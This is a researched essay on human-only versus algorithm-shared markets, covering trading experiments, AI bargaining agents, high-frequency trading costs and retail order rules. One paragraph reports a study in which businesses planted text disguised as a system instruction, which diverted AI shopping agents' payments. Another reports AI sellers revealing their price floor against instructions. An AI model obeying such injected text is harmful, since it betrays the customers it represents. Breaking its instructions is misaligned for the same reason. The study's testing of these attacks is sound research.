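The algorithm that posted offers made the market much better at moving the asset to those who valued it most, but it kept nearly all of the extra gain. The algorithm that accepted offers waited for the announcement and took outdated offers before people could withdraw them. It earned 49% more than the other algorithm, so a trading firm would have good reason to choose it. The difference between 43% and 35% was too small to show that this algorithm changed the total gains.

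These averages include large differences between people. Participants with weaker scores on a reasoning test earned more when an algorithm was present, and those with stronger scores earned less. High scorers' median earnings were 15% above low scorers' in the human-only markets but only 6% above in the markets with algorithms. People evidently exploited each other's mistakes when trading among themselves. A human-only market would protect weaker traders from software but leave them exposed to stronger human traders. Participants who disliked robots made more mistakes when an algorithm was present and earned less than in the human-only markets. They may have the most to gain from a separate market and be the most likely to want one.

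Human-only markets achieved only 35% of the possible gains in Corgnet's experiment, compared with nearly 100% in the auctions that preceded IBM's. Corgnet's task was harder because participants had to work out how an announcement affected the asset's value while the price was moving. In the earlier auctions, each trader knew exactly what a unit was worth to them and only had to find a good price. People seem to need little help from software to trade things whose value they already know, such as a used bicycle, and more help with assets whose value keeps changing.

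Human-only markets may also have larger bubbles, where the price rises far above what the asset will pay out. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, found that bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected algorithms to be trading. A human-only market would remove that expectation, and this drawback would not appear in the spread.

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) tested programs that buy the cheaper of two nearly identical assets and sell the more expensive one. The programs improved prices by bringing them closer together, but people earned less. Bao and colleagues describe an earlier draft of the paper that found no significant fall in people's earnings, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

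Telling people about the software seems to matter too. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran 18 sessions: six without software, six with software that the participants knew about, and six with software that they didn't know about. The market worked better than the human-only markets when people knew about the software and worse when they didn't. Results varied a lot between sessions, and Grossklags and Schmidt warned against trusting any experiment with one session per condition.

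### AI agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. A Claude agent then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for each employee on the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading had begun. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had.

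The company ran the market four times in parallel, and goods changed hands based on only one run. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly 12–13% on each trade. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

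The people with Haiku mostly didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model they'd had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. That is too few people to tell a modest preference from chance, so some may have sensed a difference that the survey couldn't detect.

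In *Project Deal*, the choice of model affected the results, but asking an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for people who delegate so that they can bargain with sellers on equal terms. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues. None of them negotiated for themselves, so the experiment can't show what a person would lose by refusing an agent.

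*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets with no human participants. AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer gained only if an order included every item and feature they had asked for. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

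The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. This helped the businesses that replied fastest and hurt their slower rivals and any customers who would have preferred a later offer. A shopkeeper who types replies by hand would nearly always reply last in such a market. The customers were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real ones would have noticed.

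Some models were also manipulated by tricks that would hardly work on a person. The researchers had some restaurants add text to their descriptions, disguised as a system instruction to always choose that restaurant. Attacks like this often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. Bansal and colleagues note that their software could also run markets with both people and agents, but they left this for later work.

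Experiments that pair one AI negotiator with another have had mixed results on how much a stronger model helps. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that stronger models generally won better prices in consumer bargaining, mainly when they were selling. When the seller was a weak model, the best and worst buyer models obtained price cuts that differed by only 2.6%. A shopper might gain little from paying for a better agent, while a shop could gain a lot. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates companies buying supplies, found that deals struck by the more capable GPT-5.2 left the seller more of the gains than deals struck by weaker models. Neither experiment had human customers who could feel cheated, so *Project Deal* is the main evidence on whether the losing side notices.

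Two studies suggest that people can still strike reasonable bargains without software. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, AI models and purpose-built statistical programs played the same trading games, each only against their own kind. The people achieved 54–69% of the possible gains, about the same as GPT-4o and more than Gemini 1.5 Pro (42–45%), but less than the statistical programs (74–80%). *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human and AI pairs haggling over one price. The people consistently settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, while some AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, against their instructions. The AI models in both studies are old by now, so we can't infer much about current agents from the comparison, but the human results don't depend on the model.

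### Paying to deal with people

No published experiment seems to have let traders choose a market closed to software, or pay to avoid dealing with an agent, so experiments can't yet show who would choose a human-only market or how much they would pay for it. Corgnet and colleagues assigned participants to markets with or without an algorithm, so their results show what happened to people in each market but not which one they would have picked.

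Related studies give some hints, and most of them point towards software:

- In a hiring experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), which Shahidi and colleagues cite for its finding that AI interviews can help job seekers, some applicants could choose between an AI interviewer and a human one. About 78% chose the AI. The choice was free, so it doesn't reveal what the others would have paid for a person.
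- Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, asked people what they would pay for share-price forecasts from different sources. They valued an algorithm's forecasts more highly than those of financial experts.
- In *Project Deal*, 46% said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. This was an answer to a survey question, and nobody had to hand over any money.

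In each of these, the software acts as an interviewer, an adviser or a representative. People may be happy to take an algorithm's advice and still object to trading with one.

Other experiments let people choose whether to use trading software. In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants had full control over the robots they chose. In a 2020 experiment, some of the same researchers let people hand over part of their trading to robots. Corgnet and colleagues report that its participants used the robots extensively but didn't earn more. People may have delegated out of convenience or optimism, so a fall in the number who trade by hand wouldn't prove that trading by hand had become worse.

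People who delegate to software may also become less likely to leave a bad market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates customers who depend on an expert to judge what they need, as drivers depend on a mechanic. The AI customers nearly always took part, more often than people had in an earlier experiment with the same rules. Some kept going back to the experts even when they would have earned more by staying out.

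### Why losing to software doesn't rule out a separate market

When people earn less than software in a shared market, part of the gap can be money that moved from people to the software, which could not happen in a human-only market. The relevant comparison is between what people earn in the shared market and what the same people would earn trading only with each other. If they earn much less in the shared market, they have a reason to leave it.

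De Luca and Cliff's results can illustrate how much people might gain by leaving a market they share with software. If their participants would have reached 98% efficiency by trading only with each other, in line with older human-only auctions, they would have gained between 1.5 and 5 points by avoiding ZIP and between 17 and 19 by avoiding GDX. A fee of 10% of their potential profit to use a human-only market would then be worth paying to avoid GDX but not ZIP. The value of a separate market therefore depends on how good the software is at the time, and software keeps improving. But if Corgnet's 35% is closer to what people achieve on their own, the same fee could easily exceed the gain from leaving.

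These figures are hard to apply to real markets. With £20 or $100 at stake, participants may concentrate less than they would when selling a house, and companies have little reason to tune their agents as aggressively as they would for real customers. People who have traded for half an hour are still learning, and Peng and colleagues saw some of the software's advantage disappear within a single session. Experienced traders might do better still, although professionals also produce bubbles in laboratory markets. But IBM's programs were simple and deliberately slow, and a current AI agent or high-frequency trading firm could be a much tougher opponent. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, so the gap between people and software in real markets could be larger or smaller than in the laboratory.

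The experiments also leave out the main danger that theory predicts for a separate market, a shortage of traders. Corgnet and colleagues kept the number of traders the same whether or not an algorithm took part, which makes the comparison clean. But a real human-only market would have to draw traders from a larger one and might open with very few. Pagano's models suggest that this shortage could empty the market even if its members traded well with each other. The market might instead survive because dealers faced less adverse selection there and offered better prices. To test either possibility, an experimenter would have to let people move between the two markets and run the session long enough for one to empty.

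## How small investors fared as machines took over share trading

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Programs now post most prices, but many small investors still choose their own shares and enter their own orders. Because these investors have traded against software for years with their own money, rather than for half an hour in a laboratory, their results are the best evidence of what it costs to place orders by hand in an automated market.

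These results depend on the kind of order. An immediate order, which brokers call a market order, trades at once at the best available price. A waiting order, or limit order, has a set price and stays in the order book until somebody accepts it. Immediate orders have become cheaper, while the evidence on waiting orders is mixed and often unfavourable.

Most of the fall in trading costs happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research cited in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). At that time firms were replacing people with programs, and the contest to be a few millionths of a second faster had barely begun. Small investors could therefore have gained from automation without gaining from the later race for speed.

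### How a fast trader profits from an outdated price

Suppose someone has placed an order in London to sell 500 shares at £10.00. It is the lowest offer in the book, and the highest bid is £9.99. Then the price of a futures contract on the American stock market jumps in Chicago.

1. Several trading firms' computers receive the new futures price and calculate that the London share is now worth slightly more than £10.00.
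2. Each firm sends an order to buy at £10.00, with an instruction to cancel it if it can't trade immediately. Firms that have their own shares on offer at £10.00 try to withdraw them.
3. The exchange handles these messages one at a time. The first buy order gets the person's 500 shares, and the later ones fail.
4. Other traders raise their prices, and the book settles with a bid of £10.00 and an offer of £10.01. The midpoint is now £10.005, so the winning firm has gained half a penny a share, or £2.50.

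The person received the £10.00 they asked for and may never notice that the shares were already worth more. If the futures price had fallen instead, nobody would have bought the shares, and the person would still own them as they lost value. A waiting order is therefore most likely to trade when the trade is bad for its owner.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. Every firm in the race saw the same futures price, so the winner has no private information, unlike the informed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model. The winner profits because the exchange handles messages in order of arrival, so even a tiny lead is enough to win.

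Latency arbitrage also affects people who never leave an order waiting, because professional firms that post prices lose money to it too and widen the spread to cover their losses.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody could measure these races properly, because the usual exchange records omit failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's financial regulator, obtained the complete message records for the shares of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

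The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2.

Spread over all the trading in the 350 shares, race profits came to 0.42 basis points, where a basis point is one hundredth of 1%. If the races themselves are left out of the trading volume, the figure is 0.53 basis points, which is closer to what an ordinary investor pays. For an immediate order of £5,000, the costs look like this:

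| Cost | Basis points | On a £5,000 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the spread | 3.17 | £1.59 |
| Race profits, spread over all trading | 0.42 | 21p |
| Race profits, spread over trading outside races | 0.53 | 27p |

The £1.59 includes the 27p. The 27p figure could be wrong by a factor of about two, since the researchers' estimate of worldwide race profits ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year, depending mainly on how long a race can last.

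Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this cost when they save or plan for retirement. That seems right for somebody who invests £5,000 four times a year, because they lose about £1 a year to the races. A fund that trades £1 billion loses about £53,000.

Frequent batch auctions could remove most of this cost without a separate venue for people. In these auctions, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them all at one price, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this design would make immediate trading 17% cheaper.

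People who leave orders waiting face bigger individual losses. In the average race, the price moved 1.66 basis points in the winner's favour within ten seconds, which is 83p on £5,000. In the most profitable 1% of races, it moved by at least 27 basis points, or about £13.50. Even professional firms outside the fastest six tried to cancel in time in fewer than 8% of the races that involved their orders, so a person at a keyboard has practically no chance of cancelling in time.

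Waiting can still be cheaper than trading immediately. In London, the average waiting order that traded lost only 0.2 basis points within ten seconds, or 10p on £5,000, compared with £1.59 for the immediate order. That average includes the many trades that happened outside races, but it leaves out orders that never traded, and most of the orders were from professionals.

### Canadian investors before and after a new fee

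Most exchange data doesn't identify who placed an order, but the Toronto Stock Exchange gave researchers records that did. In *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2015) used these records to follow small investors from 2006 to 2012. Small investors lost money on their immediate orders, but the losses shrank over the period and were closely related to the spread. Waiting orders made up 45% of their trading and had mixed long-run results.

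High-frequency trading grew over those years, but so did many other things that could have reduced costs. A cleaner test came on 1 April 2012, when Canada's market regulator began charging for every message sent to an exchange, including orders and cancellations, instead of only for trades. This was a natural experiment because the regulator wanted to recover its own costs rather than to help or harm small investors.

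An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013), compares March with April 2012 for 248 companies. The number of messages fell by about 30%, and the spread across the market rose by 9%. Small investors' results changed as follows:

| Small investors' average result, in basis points | March | April | Change on a $5,000 order | Clear statistical change? |
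| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-spread paid on immediate orders | 7.0 | 7.3 | 15 cents worse | No |
| Return on immediate orders by the day's close | −3.2 | −4.3 | 55 cents worse | No |
| Return on waiting orders by the day's close | −1.6 | −5.2 | $1.80 worse | Yes |

Small investors' waiting orders did worse after the machines became less active. This surprised the researchers, who had expected no change for slow traders. The orders may have done worse because better-informed traders found them relatively more attractive once the fast firms updated their prices less often and the spread widened.

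The fee mainly affected firms that post prices. The traders who sent the most messages did 74% of their trading through their own waiting orders. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about losing fast market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, than about losing firms that win races to take other people's offers.

Such a large effect is a little odd for such a small fee. At about $0.00022 per message, a typical heavy user's 250,000 messages a day would have cost around $55. Malinova and colleagues argue that firms couldn't predict the charge because it depended on how many messages everybody else sent. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), a separate study of the same fee, also found that high-frequency message traffic fell, by about 20%.

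In a later draft from 2018, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, Malinova and colleagues report that small investors paid 9% larger spreads on immediate orders after the fee, while spreads across the market rose by 13%. A 9% rise on the 7 basis points in the earlier draft is about 30 cents on $5,000. The drafts differ on whether immediate orders became more expensive for small investors, but in both, small investors did not benefit when fast market makers pulled back.

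The result may not apply directly to the United States, where wholesalers fill many small investors' orders away from the exchanges. Canadian rules sent all such orders to public markets.

### Waiting orders that don't fill

An order that never trades can cost more than one that trades at a slightly bad price. Suppose a person bids $10.00 for 500 shares when the midpoint is $10.005. If someone sells at that price, the bidder saves half a cent a share, or $2.50. If the price rises instead and the bidder gives up when the midpoint is $10.055, the shares cost $25 more than they did at the start.

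In April 2012, Australia's main stock exchange introduced a data feed that delivered market information up to seven times faster and mostly benefited high-frequency firms. In *High-frequency trading and execution costs*, Kwan and Philip (2015) compared trading in 94 large companies' shares in the three months before April with the three months after it. Relative to high-frequency traders' costs, the cost of waiting orders rose by 1.7 basis points for institutions and by 58.6 for small investors. There was no similar rise in the same months of the previous year.

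The figure for small investors would mean about $29 on a $5,000 order, which is hard to believe. The same calculation implies that before the new feed, small investors' waiting orders did about 130 basis points better than high-frequency traders', but the gap is less than half a basis point in the study's own averages. A few extreme observations may have distorted the estimate, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

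Kwan and Philip also found that fast firms gained by getting their buy orders to the front of the queue when many more people wanted to buy a share than to sell it. The price usually rises soon after such an imbalance, so this requires a forecast as well as a quick reaction to news. Fast firms became better at it once the new feed arrived, and slower traders further back were left without shares as the price went up.

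Waiting orders did worse in Canada after fast firms retreated, and in Australia after they got faster. Both results can be true if the effect depends on what the fast firms do. The Canadian fee discouraged firms from posting and updating prices, while the Australian feed helped them get ahead of other people's orders. Counting how many trades involve machines would not show this difference.

### Profits taken from small traders in American futures

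The clearest evidence of who profits at whose expense comes from futures, because one trader's gain on a contract is another's loss. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012), in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The trading records they used identified the buyer and seller in each trade. In August 2010, 65 high-frequency firms earned about $23.6 million trading the contract, before costs such as staff and computers.

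The researchers calculated how much each group of traders lost, within a minute of trading, to the firms that mostly accept other people's prices. Small traders lost $3.49 per contract, compared with $1.92 for large institutions. Each contract was worth about $50,000, so the small traders' loss was about 0.7 basis points, or 35 cents on $5,000. That is close to the London estimate, although the two figures measure different things.

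Being hard to predict evidently wasn't enough to protect small traders in this market. Software can detect the pattern institutions leave when they split their orders, but it can infer very little from a person's single order, so one might have expected small traders to do better than they did.

However, the study's "small" category included anyone who typically traded fewer than 20 contracts a day, which could be worth almost $1 million. It covered active speculators and small businesses as well as ordinary savers. The study also doesn't compare the machines with the human floor traders they replaced, who may have charged small customers more.

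### Effects on pension funds and companies

Many people own shares only through a pension or an investment fund. They never place an order, but they bear part of the fund's trading costs.

The UK Government Office for Science's *High-frequency trading and the execution costs of institutional investors* found no clear sign that high-frequency trading raised those costs. The researchers looked at upgrades that made the London Stock Exchange faster between 2007 and 2011. High-frequency trading increased after two of the four upgrades they could examine properly, but institutions' costs didn't measurably change. Prices move so much during the day that the researchers could easily have missed a cost as small as the half a basis point that Aquilina and colleagues found.

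The drafts of the Canadian study differ on how institutions fared after the fee. In the 2013 version, institutions paid wider spreads but earned better returns on their immediate orders. In the 2018 version, the cost of institutional trades using immediate orders rose by almost 29%, measured by how far the price moved against them while they traded. Like the figures for small investors, the later result suggests that fast market makers had been saving other traders money.

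High-frequency trading may also affect what companies pay to raise money. The American exchange Nasdaq made its systems faster in 2010, and high-frequency trading there increased. Nasdaq companies' cost of capital then rose on average, compared with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange. It rose for companies whose shares had previously moved little with the rest of the market, because their prices began to follow it more closely, but fell for companies with the most liquid shares. Companies whose cost of capital rose cut investment, while those whose cost fell invested relatively more.

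Investors cannot avoid a higher cost of capital by trading by hand. It means investors demand a higher return, which tends to lower the share price when the change happens and raise returns for people who buy later. A long-term saver could gain or lose, depending on when they bought.

### Losses from trading too often

Small investors can also lose money because trading has become cheap. In April 2017, Taiwan cut its tax on day trades (buying and selling the same share within a day) from 0.3% to 0.15%. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes how Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin used the change to study about 14,000 accounts that had made day trades.

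These investors' average portfolio return fell by 0.8% after the tax cut, though it should have risen by more than 1% if they had gone on trading as before. The owners of the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their day trading by 45%, compared with 22% for the owners of the largest accounts. The least sophisticated investors' annual losses rose from about 6% of their portfolios before the tax cut to about 9% after it.

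They also traded less carefully. They chose more round-number prices, such as $10.50 rather than $10.48, and were more likely to leave open orders unattended. The tax cut was worth 0.15% of each trade, but investors' average return per trade rose by only 0.1%. On a trade worth 5,000, they saved 7.50 in tax but lost 2.50 of that through worse trading. That loss is about nine times what the London races would cost on an order of the same size.

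The government changed a tax, and people responded by trading more and giving it less attention, which did not require a faster opponent. Comparing only small investors' total losses before and after a market automated could therefore lead researchers to blame the machines for losses caused by cheaper and easier trading.

But the two causes can add to each other. At the London costs, somebody who places one immediate order for £5,000 a month pays about £19 a year in half-spreads, including about £3 for the races. Somebody who places ten a week pays more than £800, including nearly £140 for the races. Machines may have reduced the cost of each trade and still left this second person worse off, if the lower cost persuaded them to trade so often. Fast firms also hope to find waiting orders that nobody is watching.

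### Trading by hand against agents that think better

People who invest occasionally with immediate orders can afford to trade shares by hand. They don't need to be quick, because the exchange offers everyone the same best price, and competition among the machines helps keep that price close to the midpoint. People who prefer waiting orders take a bigger risk, and its size is uncertain. Average costs are also a poor guide to what happens when the software fails or withdraws.

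The small costs measured in London come from an advantage in speed alone. In a race, every firm has the same information, and the winner profits only from the short delay before outdated offers disappear. An AI agent that values companies more accurately than other traders could profit for hours or days. A batch auction would not prevent this, because the agent would still have the more accurate valuation when the auction took place.

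In the London data, races accounted for about 31% of price impact, the amount by which prices move against whoever posted them. The other 69% came from trades outside the races, in which somebody may have known more or forecast better. For the average FTSE 100 share, the price impact from these other trades was about 2.4 basis points. If better agents doubled that amount and dealers passed on the full increase, the half-spread on a £5,000 order would rise from about £1.64 to £2.85. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that occasional investors could afford to trade shares by hand even against much better-informed software.

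People would have less protection where there is no public price. A buyer of shares can see the best offer and knows that one share is the same as another, but somebody renting a flat or hiring a builder has to find the options, compare them and often haggle. The 12–13% that the weaker AI model cost people in Anthropic's *Project Deal* would be at least £600 on a £5,000 purchase, compared with 27p for the London races. The percentage may be quite different for larger purchases made by hand, but the comparison shows how much more a gap in bargaining skill can cost than a gap in speed.

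Small investors can also lose less to better traders by trading rarely or holding a fund for decades. People who need a home or a roof repair can't put off dealing with the other party's software for that long.

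## Trading channels kept for people: retail orders and exchange floors

Share markets already have a few channels that favour people. Some exchanges give special treatment to retail orders, which their rules define as coming from a person rather than a trading algorithm. A few also keep a floor where human brokers and dealers meet. Both kinds of channel have survived decades of automation, although software fills most retail orders and the remaining floors operate alongside automated trading.

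### What counts as a retail order

24X National Exchange (2026), an American stock exchange, adopted a typical definition in January 2026. An order must meet five conditions:

- The broker is acting for a customer, not trading for its own profit.
- The order originates from a natural person, the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company.
- The exchange has approved the broker to send retail orders.
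- Nobody has changed the order's price or switched it between buying and selling.
- No trading algorithm or "other computerized methodology" generated the order.

The exchange relies on brokers to identify retail orders and does not check whether a person placed them. To apply, a broker submits evidence about its business, such as screenshots of its website, and attests that "substantially all" the orders it marks as retail will qualify. It must also monitor its orders, and if it passes on orders from other brokers, it must get a written assurance from each of them every year. A broker that breaks the rule can lose its status, but it can appeal to a panel of the exchange's officers or reapply after 90 days. The broker, rather than the exchange, therefore has to catch any agent that places orders through an ordinary customer's account.

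European versions are less strict about who the customer is. Cboe's *Retail Order Participation Attestation* (2025), which covers its British and Dutch share markets, also admits companies, such as a small family business, provided the broker doesn't class them as professional clients. It bars orders that originate from an algorithm, including a person's own trading program, but lets software manage how an order reaches the market.

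The label's benefits vary by exchange. At 24X, only the exchange can see the label, and it doesn't move an order up the queue, according to PolicyRisk's *24X Exchange Tags Retail Orders for Better Everyday Trading* (2026). 24X uses it mainly to set separate prices for retail orders. PolicyRisk's *24X Exchange Rolls Out Retail Order Fees and Rebates* (2026) reports that for shares under $1, a retail order that trades immediately costs 0.15% of its value, or 30 cents on $200, while one that is displayed and waits earns a rebate of the same size.

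Two of Cboe's American exchanges go further in favoring retail orders. On BYX, trading firms can post hidden offers that only retail orders can trade against, at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public price. The exchange announces that such an offer exists but not its price or size. On EDGX, displayed retail orders are filled before everyone else's at the same price.

That priority addresses one of the problems in the Australian data, where fast firms took the front of the queue and slower traders missed out. But the first order in the queue is also the first to trade when bad news makes its price out of date. The priority may therefore hurt someone who leaves an offer unattended on a busy day, even though it helps them on a quiet one.

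### From a broker's app to a wholesaler

Most small American investors' orders never reach these exchange programmes. More than 90% of those that could trade immediately go to wholesalers, according to a 2022 speech by the then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Cboe cites the figure in a proposal to change BYX's definition, published as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BYX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2024).

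Suppose the best prices on the exchanges are $10.00 to sell at and $10.02 to buy at, and someone taps "buy" for 100 shares. With invented but plausible figures, the order might go like this:

1. The broker's software sends the order to a wholesaler.
2. The wholesaler's software checks the exchanges' best prices and fills the order from the firm's own shares at $10.017. The customer saves 0.3 cents a share, or 30 cents, compared with buying on an exchange. Brokers call this price improvement.
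3. The wholesaler pays the broker 0.2 cents a share, or 20 cents, for sending the order.
4. The wholesaler buys 100 shares to replace those it sold, perhaps from another small investor who wants to sell.

The wholesaler sold at 0.7 cents a share above the $10.01 midpoint and kept 0.5 cents after paying the broker. If the midpoint rises by 0.5 cents before the wholesaler can replace the shares, the profit is gone. The wholesaler therefore cares most about how prices usually move after a customer's order.

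Prices usually move very little after a small investor's order. Lofchie (2026), in *24X National Exchange Adopts Retail Order Designation Framework*, says firms bid more aggressively for orders marked as retail because the customers probably don't have better information than the firm and are unlikely to send a flood of orders in the same direction. A person who sells shares to pay for a wedding, for example, isn't making a mistake, but the order carries no news about the company. Professionals sometimes call these "dumb orders".

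Wholesalers, which use software to trade, want these orders because people placed them, so this is one of the few human channels that doesn't need a subsidy. The benefit goes mainly to people who trade immediately. The *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2025) from Robinhood, a popular American share-trading app, shows that about 53% of the orders it covers in large American companies' shares in July 2025 were ready to trade at once, while 37% were waiting orders.

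### How much the price improves

Schwarz, Barber, Huang, Jorion and Odean measured this with their own money in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*. They opened six accounts at five American brokers and placed about 85,000 immediate orders between December 2021 and June 2022, sending the same order from several accounts at once. Any difference in price therefore came from how the brokers' orders were handled, not from the choice of share or the timing.

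Before commission, the average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% in the best account to 0.46% in the worst, or from $3.50 to $23 on $5,000 of shares. The London races described in the previous section would cost about 54p on the same two trades. The shares and the countries differ, but a small investor probably has much more to gain from choosing a good broker than from avoiding high-frequency traders.

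The gap arose because the same wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for identical trades. Payments to brokers were too small to explain it. One possible reason is that a wholesaler prices a broker's customers as a group. If broker A's customers tend to buy just before prices rise, the wholesaler would offer all of them a worse price, including people who trade only twice a year. Customers can't easily see the difference, because they would have to place the same order with two brokers at once.

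The experiment used small orders and included some shares that few people trade. Someone who buys shares only in the largest companies should expect lower costs, and probably a smaller gap between brokers.

### Does the public market lose out?

Critics also accuse wholesalers of cream-skimming, because the exchanges lose their safest orders. Ernst and Spatt (2023) list this in *Payment for Order Flow and the Retail Trading Experience* as one of three common worries about paying brokers for orders. The others are that the payments distort where brokers send orders and give brokers a reason to encourage too much trading.

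The same problem makes price improvement a misleading measure. In the earlier example with 100 traders, the half-spread in the open market rose from 0.20 to 0.40 after 50 uninformed people left. Suppose a wholesaler then serves those 50 people at a half-spread of 0.30. Their statements would show a price improvement of 0.10 over the open market, even though they would each pay 0.10 more than before the markets separated.

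The SEC made the opposing argument when it approved BYX's programme in 2012. It reasoned that firms prefer to offer better prices to less informed customers, and that without such offers small investors would face spreads wide enough to cover the firms' losses to professionals. Sending every order to one exchange would make small investors help cover those losses again. The change would benefit pension funds and other large traders, some of which manage small investors' savings, so a household could gain through its savings even if it lost on its own trades.

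It's hard to say which effect is larger, because nobody can observe what American spreads would be if the orders came back. In December 2022 the SEC proposed a compromise in which small investors' orders would go through brief auctions, open to any firm, before a wholesaler could fill them. It estimated that weak competition was costing these investors about $1.5 billion a year. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

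Exchanges have kept trying to win retail orders with their own programmes. In January 2026 the SEC published a Cboe plan to introduce hidden offers for retail orders on its EDGX exchange (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing*, 2026). Programmes like this bring more trading onto a public exchange, but hidden offers don't narrow the displayed spread that everybody else pays.

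### AI agents in small investors' accounts

The retail category depends on a link between who places an order and how much the order reveals. AI agents weaken that link. Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents on 27 May 2026. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent gets a separate account and can trade only with the money the customer puts in it. At first, the agent could trade only shares.

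By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, The Information reports, and some were using them for research or to see whether an agent could outperform their own trading. In late September Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on either OpenAI or Anthropic models. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that over 150,000 customers, or about 0.5%, had agent accounts by then, and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data.

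The rules were not written with these customers in mind. In 2012 SIFMA, an industry group, warned that a ban on "computerized methodologies" could be read to exclude any order that didn't arrive by telephone. Cboe tried to fix this in 2024 by proposing that software could create and manage a retail order as long as a person had entered either the order or the "investment criteria" behind it. Automated investment services, which ask about a customer's age and goals and then buy a suitable mix of funds, would clearly have qualified. Orders that an algorithm generated from price movements without a person entering terms or criteria would not have. Cboe also excluded individuals who trade like professionals, for example by trying to profit from short-term price movements.

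Typical instructions to Robinhood's agents show how much depends on the wording. The first and last come from Roberts, and the other two are adapted from Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The verdicts rest on a plain reading of the two texts because no regulator has ruled on these cases.

| Instruction to the agent | 24X's 2026 rule | Cboe's 2024 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy $200 of Ford shares | Probably retail | Retail |
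| Keep 20% in one share and 80% in another | Doubtful, since software works out each order | Probably retail |
| Buy $100 of a share whenever it falls 2% in a day | Doubtful | Unclear, since a person set the terms but a price movement triggers the order |
| Look for opportunities overnight | Not retail | Probably not retail |

Robinhood classes the account as a "self-directed, individual investing account" and tells customers in *Trading with your agent* that "all investment decisions are yours". This wording means the customer bears the losses, but it doesn't establish whether a person or an agent originated an order. The same page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has allowed it to.

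Having customers confirm each trade may not help either. In the ready-made version, customers approve every trade unless they switch this off, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. But if an agent picks the share, the amount and the moment, the order arguably originated with the agent, even if a person then approved it. ESMA takes this view of approved orders under European law. The American rules are worded differently, so an exchange could decide otherwise.

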